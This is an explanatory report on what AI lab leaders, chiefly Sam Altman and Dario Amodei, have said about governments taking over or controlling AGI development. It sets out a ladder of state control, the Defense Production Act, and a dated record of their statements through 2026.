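# What frontier AI leaders say about governments taking over AGI development

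## What would it mean for a government to take over AGI development?

A government takes over AGI development when it replaces private companies in deciding which advanced AI systems to build and who may use them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Private companies lead the effort to build both. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that this is unusual for such an important technology, since the state was closely involved in nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications from the start.

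Speakers define AGI differently. Hastings-Woodhouse defines it as AI that matches or exceeds humans in every cognitive area, which is a higher bar than the definition above. Two people who agree about the technology can therefore give different years for a government stepping in "when AGI arrives".

The companies that train the most capable models are called frontier labs. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In August 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as the lab's chief executive, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, and became chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, now runs the lab and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish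 engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*. Alexandr Wang leads AI at Meta, Mustafa Suleyman leads it at Microsoft, and Elon Musk heads SpaceXAI, formerly xAI.

For years, the idea of a government takeover came up mainly among AI safety researchers, in classified policy discussions, and in scenario exercises. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (June 2026) says that a dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the US Department of War over military uses of Claude brought the idea to public attention.

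### A ladder of state control

"Takeover" can mean anything from a strict inspector to a state-owned company. The possibilities run roughly as follows, from the lightest to the heaviest.

1. Required testing. The company must check its models for dangers and show the state what it finds. President Biden's executive order of 2023 came close to this. It made companies notify the government before very large training runs (above 10^26 arithmetic operations) and disclose the results of their safety tests, though it never prescribed particular tests. President Trump scrapped those rules in 2025.

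2. Power to block a release. The state can hold back a finished model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes an orderly version, a "release gate" at which regulators read independent test results and then either allow the launch or demand more tests and safeguards. A disorderly version occurred in June 2026, when the US government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model after Amazon reported a way around its safeguards.

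3. Compelled contracts. The state places an order and the company must fill it ahead of its other customers. The US law for this is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Trump applied to ventilators and protective equipment in March 2020 and which US officials threatened to use against Anthropic in 2026.

4. A public shareholding. The state owns part of the company, as the US government now owns part of the chipmaker Intel. Altman has reportedly floated a five percent public stake in each leading AI company, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, a stake, and Trump has praised the general idea of a public "partnership", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*.

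5. A state-directed consortium. The labs keep their owners but pool chips, staff and research in one programme, and a government agency sets its goals. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. With the labs as contractors, such a programme would belong here.

6. Full nationalization. The state takes ownership of a company or its assets. Congress might, for example, pass a law under which the Treasury buys out every OpenAI shareholder and appoints new management. The United States has done nothing of the kind, although a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence.

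7. An international project. Several states build AGI together, an arrangement that people often compare with CERN, the European physics laboratory. In Belfield's version, the United States, its allies and the companies agree on a pilot project, increase the funding if the pilot works, and then absorb the remaining frontier projects.

The order is only approximate, because a government's control over a company doesn't always match its ownership stake. A five percent shareholding leaves the managers in charge, while an export order can keep a finished product off the market even if the state owns no shares. A "golden share" carries a veto over major decisions however small the holding. For this reason, the Cairo Review treats ownership as less important than who holds the models, who can authorize a release, who gets access and who has the final say.

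An international agency that inspects AI companies differs from an international project to build AGI. The usual model for such an agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Belfield proposes a counterpart that would monitor national AI rules while others continued to build the models. Someone who calls for "an IAEA for AI" is asking for inspectors, so it is wrong to report that they want governments to build AGI.

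Strictly speaking, nationalization means that the state takes ownership of a company. In soft nationalization, the state directs a private company through contracts, orders or access rules but leaves the owners in place. Where soft nationalization begins is a matter of judgement. Required testing alone should not count, since drug companies need official approval before they sell a medicine and hardly anyone calls them nationalized. A sensible threshold is the point at which officials start to choose what a lab builds or whom it serves. The Cairo Review sets a lower threshold, placing Biden's reporting rules on the "soft-nationalization path" and concluding that soft nationalization in the United States is "already underway". That conclusion would need more support under the higher threshold, and the Fable 5 restriction would be the best evidence for it.

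American practice in mid-2026 was hard to place on the ladder. Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary process for labs to give the government 30 days of access to a model before release, and it rejected licensing. But Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both got government "nods" before widely releasing their latest models, after negotiations with several agencies and threats of export controls. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release. If a lab leader said that July that the government did not control releases, that would have been legally correct but may not have been true in practice.

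The Cairo Review expects any further movement to come in stages. The government first gains sight of what the labs are doing, through reports, evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters. It then attaches conditions to some training runs and launches. After that come classified development work, secure facilities and government direction of computing capacity. Outright nationalization becomes a serious option only if those steps fail or a crisis intervenes. Four events could speed things up:

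- a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, for instance in hacking or biology;
- a major training run that officials learn about too late;
- a military that has come to depend on frontier models;
- a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

This is one analyst's untested model. It is useful mainly because many predictions of a "takeover" leave out the intermediate steps, and a speaker may have only one of those steps in mind.

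### Controlling the chips instead of the company

A government that wanted a single AGI project could control access to computing power, or "compute", instead of buying the labs. Every lab needs enormous amounts of compute, which is physical, expensive and easy to detect. Belfield estimated in 2024 that the largest training run of 2030 could need tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of electricity, about the demand of a city of a million people. Few organizations could pay for that. The supply chain is also concentrated. Many of its steps have only one to three companies, while each of the goods covered by international nuclear export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A state could require a company to accept oversight before gathering that many chips, so that permission to hold them would work as a licence to build frontier AI.

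Hastings-Woodhouse extends the same idea to a US government AGI project. A president who found that advanced chips were scarce and essential to national defense could order chipmakers and cloud companies to serve the federal project first, and could assign existing data-centre capacity to it. Labs outside the project would keep their shareholders, offices and current models, but would lack the chips to train new ones. They could join on the government's terms or fall behind. The effect would be close to a ban on frontier training outside the project, even though no shares had changed hands.

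The Defense Production Act is broadly worded, but whether it allows this is disputed. *Priority in contracts and orders*, the official text on govinfo, lets the president require companies to accept defense-related orders and put them first, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defense. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to civilian supply. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that a literal reading appears to permit a monopoly on compute, but that its feasibility is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

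The text also excludes contracts of employment from the power to compel performance. A president could try to claim a lab's data centre under this section, but could not use it to make the lab's researchers come to work.

Most of the act's powers are also temporary and were due to expire on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding bill, moved that date to December 11. The bill became law in early September, as GovConWire reported in *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A separate House bill would renew the act for five years but narrow the power to compel. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president could use that power only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. Since the president declares national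 emergencies, this condition might not limit the power much. Trump had already used other parts of the act for minerals and energy, but Axios noted that he had not invoked it against the AI companies by July 2026.

Controlling chips also has a technical weakness. Belfield assumes that better models will keep needing far more compute. If developers adopt training methods that need less compute, or learn to split a training run across many small sites, a state could control the big data centres and still miss an important project.

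### Forecasts, preferences, warnings and bargaining

People in the labs say several different kinds of thing about governments, and quotations tend to blur them.

A forecast is what the speaker thinks will happen, for example "By 2029 the Pentagon will decide which models we train." Events can prove it right or wrong if it has a date and it is clear what would count. A preference is what the speaker wants, such as "A democratic government ought to be in charge of this." Since events cannot refute a preference, it is more useful to compare it with conduct, including what the speaker's company lobbies for.

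A warning is a claim about what will follow from someone's conduct, such as "If the labs refuse to work with the military, Washington will seize them." It contains only a conditional forecast, so if the labs cooperate and no seizure follows, the warning has not failed and may even have worked.

A bargaining statement is one that a speaker makes to win favorable terms. "Keep the testing voluntary and nobody will need a takeover" is an obvious example if Congress is considering a bill to make testing compulsory. The words alone rarely prove this purpose, so the evidence has to come from the circumstances, such as a contract under negotiation, a pending law, or a share sale. A bargaining statement can also be sincere. An executive may want lighter rules, believe they are best for everyone, and say so when it helps the company most.

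Many remarks mix these kinds. An invented example is "Government should probably run this, but I doubt it will." The first half expresses a mild preference for state control, and the second half forecasts that it probably won't happen. A newspaper could accurately quote only the first half and make the speaker seem an advocate of nationalization, or quote only the second and make the same person seem a sceptic.

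The sentence also leaves a lot out. "Run" suggests at least a state-directed consortium, but it could mean full nationalization or an international project. The speaker gives no date and does not say which government. The sentence is not a warning, because it does not make the outcome depend on what anyone does. Whether it is bargaining depends on where the speaker said it. In a private conversation it may be just an opinion, but at a Senate hearing on new AI rules it could be an easy way to look public-spirited, since an executive risks little by endorsing a policy they do not expect to happen.

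### What counts as evidence

On-the-record statements come first. These are interviews, testimony, speeches, and essays or posts under the speaker's own name. In July 2026, for example, Altman told CNBC that government vetting of OpenAI's latest model had been "a very productive process", as Axios reported. The speaker and setting are clear, so the quote is good evidence of what Altman chose to say in public, but weaker evidence of what he privately thought of the vetting.

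Leaked remarks come next. An internal message or a secretly recorded meeting may be more candid than an interview, but the person who leaks it chooses the excerpt, and the context is often missing. Second-hand reports come last, because the reader has only someone else's account of what a leader said or believes. Altman's five percent proposal, for example, reached Moon's readers through a summary of a Financial Times story.

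Every statement needs its date and setting. A remark about state control made in 2023 came before any US administration had restricted a frontier model, while one made in July 2026 came a month after such a restriction. Chief executives also speak differently to investors, senators and friendly podcast hosts. Job titles need dates too, since Hassabis was the head of a frontier lab until August 2026 and has been its chair since then.

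This report does not treat silence as a view, because a leader who has never mentioned nationalization may think it unlikely, fear it, or be following a lawyer's advice.

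## What does Sam Altman expect?

Sam Altman gave his most direct answer in February 2026, when he said that a government project to build AGI might be better than a private one but did not seem likely. He gave no date or probability. Most of his other remarks about governments concern inspection, funding or military use, and the earliest predate OpenAI.

### From 2015 to 2025

On May 25, 2015, Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to ask whether the firm should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman thought AI was almost certainly coming anyway, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. He was proposing a private project, so the phrase is not evidence that he supported a state one. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, the researchers would earn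 startup-like pay, and the government's only role would be as a regulator whose rules the project would support.

Altman gave governments a larger role in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which he wrote in February 2023. He wanted major governments to "have insight about training runs above a certain scale", which is the lowest rung on the ladder of government involvement. On May 16 he proposed to a Senate subcommittee a new agency that would license any effort above a certain level of capability and revoke the licenses of labs that broke safety standards. Such an agency could block a release.

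Six days later Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* on OpenAI's website. They argued that the leading developers would have to coordinate. Major governments could "set up a project that many current efforts become part of", or the developers could agree to limit how fast AI capability grew each year. They also thought the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, which would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment for any effort above a certain threshold of capability or compute. Companies could begin by following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then enforce them.

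A project set up by several governments is the highest level of government involvement, and a lab that joined one would presumably give up its independence. But the three founders said only that governments "could" do this, and they also offered an alternative that would keep every lab private. They were firmer about the inspectors. The post is good evidence that Altman had thought about a government-led project by 2023, but not that he preferred one.

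In New Delhi on June 7, 2023, Altman said that "some nationally funded AI effort feels like a good idea". *OpenAI's Sam Altman says governments should back A.I. research* (Phartiyal, 2023) reports that he was talking about countries such as India funding research that could improve public services like health care. He thought governments were behind on adopting AI in those services. India would pay for the research and the frontier labs would carry on as before, so he was not calling for a state AGI lab or any other form of government takeover.

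A year later, Altman described the state as a partner. In a July 2024 *Washington Post* op-ed, *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one*, he asked the US government to develop security measures with AI companies so that an American-led coalition "maintains the lead in current and future models". Under his proposal, public-private partnerships would build the infrastructure, and the private sector would keep innovating.

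In May 2025 Altman seemed to reverse his support for licensing. When Ted Cruz asked at a Senate hearing how much a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval would harm America's chances in the AI race, Altman said it would be "disastrous". The question was leading, and a license for a handful of extremely capable systems is narrower than prior approval for AI in general. Even so, it's hard to tell from the two hearings whether Altman wanted the state to be able to stop a release. That November he suggested that governments build and own AI infrastructure, as AFP reported in SpaceDaily's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* (2025), but owning data centres is different from deciding which models to train.

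### The question session on X

Altman took questions on X on February 28, 2026. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*, this was the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic. OpenAI had just agreed to supply its models to the Pentagon's classified networks, which angered many people, including some OpenAI staff.

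Altman felt that the threat of nationalization lay behind many of the questions he was asked. He said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that this didn't "seem super likely on the current trajectory". He also thought a close partnership between governments and the companies building the technology was "super important". Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, and Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* both quote parts of this answer. Altman said he had thought about what would happen next, but "I obviously don't know".

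The first step is a weak preference, since "might" commits Altman to very little. He also didn't describe the project, so it could fit any of the ladder's top three rungs.

The second step is a forecast that would be hard to prove wrong. It has no date, and "super likely" is compatible with any probability up to about 50%. It is also conditional on "the current trajectory", so if the US government seized a lab the following year, Altman could fairly say that the trajectory had changed.

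The third step is the one that resembles OpenAI's business. The company had signed a partnership with the government the day before, and Altman was defending it. He told the same audience that a good relationship between the government and the companies would be critical "over the next couple of years". This preference sounds sincere, but it also served his side of an ongoing dispute, so it resembles a bargaining statement in some ways.

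Altman also discussed who should have the final say over military use in several other answers. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic* reproduces many of them. Altman didn't think the unelected leaders of private companies should have as much power as an elected government. He said OpenAI would turn its models off if the Pentagon broke the contract's rules, but not because it disagreed with a lawful military decision. "We trust their authority," he wrote. He suspected Anthropic had wanted more operational control than OpenAI did.

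According to Kahn, Altman was also "terrified" that AI companies might come to act as if they outranked the government, but he said he would be just as frightened of a government that decided mass domestic surveillance was acceptable. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports a pledge that OpenAI would refuse to take part in such surveillance even if it became legal, because it would violate the Constitution. Altman's deference therefore had a limit, which OpenAI would decide for itself.

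These answers are about who controls the military's use of AI, while the remark about a government project is about who builds AGI. An elected government can have the final say over how its army uses a model while a private company decides what to train, what to release and what to sell to everyone else. Altman firmly supported government control over military use that weekend, but he supported handing over the building of AGI only in the one hedged sentence.

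### Mulligan's answer

A software developer from Missouri asked whether OpenAI's government contracts would compel it to give the Defense Department access to an AGI if the company built one that passed even its own test for AGI.

Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships and was once chief of staff to the Army secretary, answered "No", explaining, "We control which models we deploy". Slashdot's summary limits this to the present, but doesn't quote her saying so.

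Her reply fits the terms OpenAI published. *Our agreement with the Department of War* states that the models run only in the cloud, behind safety systems that OpenAI operates and updates, and that the Pentagon may use the models "for all lawful purposes". Mulligan also said during the session that OpenAI controlled how it trained its models and which requests they refused. Under those terms, the Pentagon has bought a service and has no claim on what OpenAI develops next.

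But both the question and Mulligan's answer were about contracts. A president who wanted an AGI wouldn't need a clause in OpenAI's contract if the Defense Production Act or a new law allowed an order. Mulligan made no prediction about that. Outsiders also couldn't check her claim against the full agreement, because OpenAI had published only part of it and said government rules on classified systems prevented it from releasing the rest. Her colleague Boaz Barak, who works on alignment, was less confident about contracts in general. Kahn reports his view that technology companies would always depend somewhat on how the Pentagon interpreted the terms. Four months later, the restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 showed that a lab's control over deployment could be interrupted.

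Between them, Altman and Mulligan described a company that would defer to the state on lawful uses of the models it sold, but decide for itself which models to sell. That falls short of soft nationalization as long as OpenAI is free to refuse a sale.

Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript* describes a tense all-hands meeting four days after the deal, at which Altman admitted that the announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and told employees that they had little influence over how the military would use the technology. "You don't get to weigh in on that," he said. This message was unwelcome to employees and matched what he had told the public on Saturday, which is some evidence that he meant it.

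### From military use to superintelligence

By the summer of 2026, Altman was talking less about the Pentagon and more about who might end up with too much power. In June, shortly after OpenAI announced its plan to go public, he and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published an essay on the company's strategy. According to *OpenAI官宣IPO后，Altman发文阐述“三大目标*, a Chinese-language article by 赵, they wanted there eventually to be an international organization that would coordinate the main AI research efforts and, if necessary, slow them down together. They also wrote that no small group of companies, governments or individuals should monopolize the future of AI.

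The word "governments" matters because a national AGI project of the kind Altman had said in February might be better would put the most powerful technology in the world in the hands of one government. He could reconcile the two statements by saying that a democratic state shares its power widely, or that he had meant an international project, but he doesn't seem to have done so. The share offer that Moon described followed in July.

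Altman spoke about the same fear to the podcaster David Senra in August. He worried that a few companies or people would control AI, and that people frightened of the technology would help them by offering to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, reads this as a jab at Dario Amodei and his support for stronger regulation. That's plausible, though Altman names no one in the quoted remarks. His argument would apply at least as well to a government that seized the labs in the name of safety.

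Altman said less about state control in his September interviews than the headlines might suggest. He told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at a G20 meeting in North Carolina that "people should run the future, not AI", as Allen reported in *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). That would apply equally to a future run by Congress, OpenAI's board or voters, so it doesn't show whether he favors a government takeover. He also told Axios that progress on safety would from now on determine the pace of OpenAI's releases.

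Altman was more specific about institutions in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), where he asked for common standards among the labs, more coordination between companies and governments, and cooperation between the United States and China on safety rules while they compete. OpenAI itself would have to make a credible safety case before training or deploying a model. On September 23 he took the request for global standards to the UN Security Council and said that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). These are all things he wants, not things he predicts, and they stop short of a government takeover.

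In the Fortune interview, Altman accepted a definition of AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically useful work, then warned against getting "too hung up" on whether a system qualified. Brockman had already welcomed everyone to "the AGI era" after the release of GPT-6 Astra. If Brockman was right, private companies had built AGI, and it was too late for the government project Altman had mused about in February. A government could still take over the labs or run the effort to build superintelligence, but Altman has never said whether his old preference extends to one stepping in after AGI has been built.

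### The three endgames

In mid-October 2026, Altman spoke to OpenAI's staff about how the race to superintelligence might end. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported the talk on October 19 and presented the endgames as "three proposals the industry has discussed". Its account is second-hand, from two people who knew what was said at the meeting.

One endgame is an international inspectorate, modeled on the IAEA, that would enforce safety standards. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) explains that the leading developers would continue their research, but a model that reached a certain level of capability would trigger inspections and safety requirements. According to the fullest account, 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路*, every country that develops frontier models would have to take part.

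Altman called another the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis's proposal about ten years ago for an AI counterpart to CERN. The main AI companies would in effect merge, or would channel their results through a single body, which would supply new models to the participating countries. Of the three, only this plan would move AGI development from the separate labs to a joint institution. Governments fund and govern CERN, but the accounts of Altman's talk mention countries only as recipients of the models. That leaves the role of states unclear, and the companies could conceivably merge while their shareholders keep control.

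In the "Eliezer plan", named after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one developer is the first to build AI that can improve itself. The developer then uses the resulting wealth to cut every rival off from computing power, or to "melt everyone else's GPUs" (the chips that train AI models). The plan involves no government, so if it worked, a private company would hold a kind of power that states normally keep for themselves.

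Altman favoured the inspectorate. *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (The News International, 2026) quotes him as saying of the single winner, "Obviously I think that one's terrible", and 龙 adds that he included it only for completeness. Some employees took the name as a veiled criticism of Anthropic, because Yudkowsky has ties to some of its central figures. None of the accounts reports Altman endorsing the merger or ruling it out.

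Altman's preferred endgame is again on the lower rungs, with private companies building AGI and an international body inspecting them. None of the three ideas he described was a project run by the US government alone, which is what most Americans would understand by "a government project". He was describing ideas that other people in the industry had put forward, so the omission shouldn't be given too much weight. But it would have been a natural place to mention a solution he had thought about "for a long time".

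Altman also acknowledged that both the inspectorate and the merger would need large-scale coordination among companies or governments, and he told staff that OpenAI could not give ground to its competitors in the meantime. He said OpenAI would have to decide within the next year which path to push for. Outsiders can check whether it does, which isn't true of most of his other statements. By October 2027 the company should be lobbying for a particular arrangement. If it is still calling for coordination in general terms, the talk will look more like reassurance for worried employees than a plan.

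At the end of November, Altman and Brockman proposed that the labs agree on limits to how smart superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In 2023, they had offered a similar idea, an agreed limit on the growth of capability, as an alternative to a government-run project.

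### One view or several?

Altman may have thought since 2023 that a government project would be better in principle but unlikely in practice, or he may say different things to different people. The table lists his main statements and their audiences. The last column gives the nearest rung, from 1 (required testing) to 7 (an international project).

| Date | Audience | Position | Kind | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
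| May 2015 | Elon Musk, by email | A private "Manhattan Project for AI" | Preference | None |
| May 2023 | US senators | A licensing agency | Preference | 2 |
| May 2023 | Readers of OpenAI's website | International inspectors, with an intergovernmental project as one option | Preference | 1–2, possibly 7 |
| June 2023 | A business event in New Delhi | National funding for AI in public services | Preference | None |
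| May 2025 | US senators | Prior approval would be "disastrous" | Warning | Against 2 |
| February 2026 | The public, during the Pentagon dispute | A government project might be better but is not very likely | Preference and forecast | 5, 6 or 7 |
| June 2026 | The public, before a share sale | An international coordinator, and no monopoly by a few governments | Preference | 1–2 |
| October 2026 | OpenAI staff | International inspectors | Preference | 1–2 |
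| November 2026 | Other labs and the public | Agreed limits on capability | Preference | None |

One reason to think Altman has held a single stable view is that he keeps returning to the same ideas. He proposed an IAEA for superintelligence in 2023 and still preferred it to the alternatives when he spoke to his staff more than three years later, after several generations of models and a change of president. His idea of a coordinated slowdown is just as old. His private and public remarks also agree where they can be compared, as they did in March 2026 on the army's authority over lawful uses. He can also consistently want a public project, think it won't happen, and run a private one in the meantime. He reasoned similarly in 2015, when he thought nobody could stop AI and concluded that he had better help build it. On this reading, his February remark was a candid answer to a question that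 people rarely ask him so bluntly.

One argument that Altman holds several views is the timing of his statements. He spoke most favorably of a government project on the weekend when critics were accusing him of opportunism over a government contract. He listed governments among the possible monopolists when a share sale was coming. Between two Senate hearings, his position on licensing changed in the same direction as Washington politics. Another argument is OpenAI's conduct. When the company published policy ideas in April 2026, which Altman compared to the New Deal, critics told Fortune, in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), that its behavior contradicted those ideas. One of them, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine a California transparency law. If Calvin is right, Altman gave up nothing by telling the public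 that the state should perhaps build AGI, since his company still fought a law requiring it to publish safety information.

Altman has repeatedly supported international inspection, to different audiences and in private, which is strong evidence that he has held this view consistently. The evidence that he has consistently favored a government project is weak, because he has clearly raised the idea only twice, in 2023 as one of two options and in 2026 as something that "might be better". He may have privately thought this "for a long time", as he says, but his public statements before 2026 don't show a settled preference. His emphasis does seem to have changed over time, but mostly on how much power a national regulator should have over releases, which is a separate question from who should build AGI.

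If he does hold the preference, it has not visibly affected what he asks governments to do. He asked the Senate for licenses and the Security Council for standards. He did not ask either of them for a public project to build AGI, although they could have started one.

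## What does Dario Amodei expect?

Dario Amodei expects governments to share control of the most powerful AI, but he does not want them to take over the labs. In a Bloomberg interview broadcast in June 2026, he said it was "dangerous and unstable" for private companies to build AI with so little government involvement, but he opposed an outright takeover because he is also afraid of governments having the technology. He has given roughly the same answer each time he has discussed who should control AI since 2023.

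Amodei usually talks about "powerful AI" or a "country of geniuses in a data center" instead of AGI. In early 2025 he asked Jordan Schneider, who runs the ChinaTalk newsletter, to imagine a new country of 10 million people, all of them "polymathic Nobel Prize winners". That would be much more capable than AGI, and closer to superintelligence. Amodei thought AI like this would greatly increase a nation's power, including in intelligence and defense, which helps explain why he assumes states will get involved.

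### The 2023 interview

In August 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei who would control superhuman models in five years if the right people had them. Amodei expected "substantial involvement of some kind of government or assembly of government bodies" by then, which would be August 2028. This is a modest forecast, because many people would already call the restriction on Fable 5 substantial involvement.

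Amodei thought it would be naive to hand a model to the United Nations or to "whoever happens to be in office at a given time". He preferred a "politically legitimate process" with roles for the people building the technology, elected authorities and everyone it affected. When Patel asked what such a process would look like, Amodei said nobody could know in advance and suggested experimenting while the models were still weak.

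Patel pressed him about Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who would gradually gain the power to appoint most of the company's board. He asked whether the trust would control AGI if it controlled Anthropic and Anthropic had AGI. Amodei replied that the trust made decisions for Anthropic, but that this didn't mean Anthropic or any other single entity should make decisions about AGI on behalf of humanity. He said the trust might need members from around the world, or "some broad committee somewhere" might manage every company's AGI, but he didn't know. If states ran such a committee, it would be a form of government takeover, even if the companies still built the AGI.

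Elsewhere in the interview, Amodei was more open to state control. He said that unsolved safety problems could justify "a certain amount of centralized control from the government until we've solved these problems". He also said Anthropic supported decisions not to scale up models as fast as possible, including when governments enforced them. He saw central control as temporary, since he thought any good future had to end up "more decentralized". But he didn't say how to judge when the safety problems were solved, and a government with that much control would have reasons to say that they weren't.

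Patel also asked when AGI development would have to move somewhere like Los Alamos, where the US government built the atomic bomb. Amodei recalled a running joke that AGI would come from a data center next to a nuclear power plant next to a bunker. He said "something like that might happen", though less cartoonishly, if progress was as fast as he feared. He later explained that the bunker was a metaphor and went on to describe guarding chips and models against theft. These remarks are not a prediction of a second Manhattan Project.

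### A coalition of democracies

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in powerful AI by securing the supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping advanced chips from their adversaries. The democracies would use AI to become militarily superior and would share its benefits with countries that supported the coalition.

This plan for national strategy didn't require any government to own a lab. Democracies could get their lead by buying from private companies, as they do with fighter jets. But the coalition would have to decide which countries got the best models and make sure its armies had them. Officials would then be choosing whom the labs served, which is where soft nationalization begins. The plan is hard to carry out without some soft nationalization, whether or not Amodei thought of it in those terms.

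In November 2025, Amodei told CBS's *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI. When asked who had elected him and Altman, he answered "No one" (Fortune, 2025). He was arguing for regulation, so his discomfort doesn't show that he wanted the state to build AI itself.

In January 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of powerful AI. It lists AI companies and governments, including democratic ones, among those who might use the technology to seize power. He discussed the essay the next month in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said he was skeptical that three or four companies "all building models that are derived from the same thing" would keep one another in check. If the companies' models have similar weaknesses, one company's model may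 not help when another's goes wrong.

Amodei thought that in the long run the world would need "some architecture of governance" that could manage huge numbers of AI systems, and companies made up of people and AIs, while preserving human freedom. It would probably include AI that watched for threats such as engineered diseases, with protections for civil liberties, and governments might have to cooperate to build it. He said people would get used to the technology and work out the rules by trial and error if they had a hundred years to prepare, but he expected to have far less time. He put the chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years at 90 percent, but gave no probability for how governments would respond.

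For the near term, Amodei asked only that the federal government require transparency from the labs, under a single standard that would override state laws. If the evidence of danger grew, which he thought could happen "as soon as later this year", Congress could pass targeted laws, such as one requiring every lab to install filters that block bioweapons requests. He had opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws because it came with no federal rules to replace them.

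In the interview, Amodei imagined a law that would let legislators shape the models themselves. Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution", a written statement of principles, and under this law every company's constitution would have to open with the same official section, which would take precedence over the rest. He called the idea crazy and said he wouldn't do it, because it was too rigid. On letting the state decide what a model should be like, he went little further than wondering whether a "much less heavy-handed version" might work.

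He was more ambitious about foreign policy. He thought AI would at some point give one country or coalition a large military advantage, and that a negotiation over the "rules of the road" would follow. He wanted democracies to negotiate from the stronger position, and preferred a coalition to the United States alone, although that would take more cooperation than countries "currently seem to want". He did not think the country or coalition in the lead should simply announce that it was in charge. When Patel quoted a line from the essay suggesting that people could not accept autocracy once powerful AI existed, Amodei said he had been exploring that view, not necessarily endorsing it.

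Amodei also worried about governments using AI to oppress their own people, and gave the example of a state that was already authoritarian. Later that month he was refusing to let the US government use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

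### The Bloomberg interview

Emily Chang interviewed Amodei for Bloomberg at Anthropic's headquarters on April 30, 2026, according to a photo caption in Egypt Independent. The programme, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), came out on June 10. If his answer about a takeover dates from April, he wasn't reacting to the government's restriction of Fable 5, which came later.

In the *Inside Anthropic* (2026) transcript, about 36 minutes in, Chang asked Amodei why the government wouldn't take Anthropic over, and why it would let a private company control such a powerful technology. Amodei called this "a very serious question" and said he shared the concerns behind it, but he didn't think the government should "outright take us over". He argued that every earlier powerful technology had been created by the government or had started with it, including nuclear weapons, the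 internet, GPS and cell phones. He said AI was the first to come from the private sector, with the government "coming in late to the game", and he called this dangerous, unstable and "not the situation I would have chosen". He was scared of companies having the technology and "also scared of government having it". He wanted basic regulation, particularly mandatory testing and auditing of models before release.

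Amodei's account of the history is too simple. The Wright brothers built their airplane with their own money, and Motorola made the first handheld cell phone. Nuclear weapons, GPS and the internet fit his account much better, and they may be enough to support his argument. In those cases the government had its own experts and years of experience with the technology before private companies did much with it. With AI, officials have to learn what a model can do from the company that wants to sell it. That is good reason to think the government is poorly placed to oversee the labs, but it doesn't show that the government should have built AI itself.

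Amodei came closest to a forecast when he called the situation "unstable." He seems to expect the balance between the labs and the state to change, but he didn't say when or in which direction. Almost any change would therefore fit his prediction, from new testing rules to the seizure of a lab.

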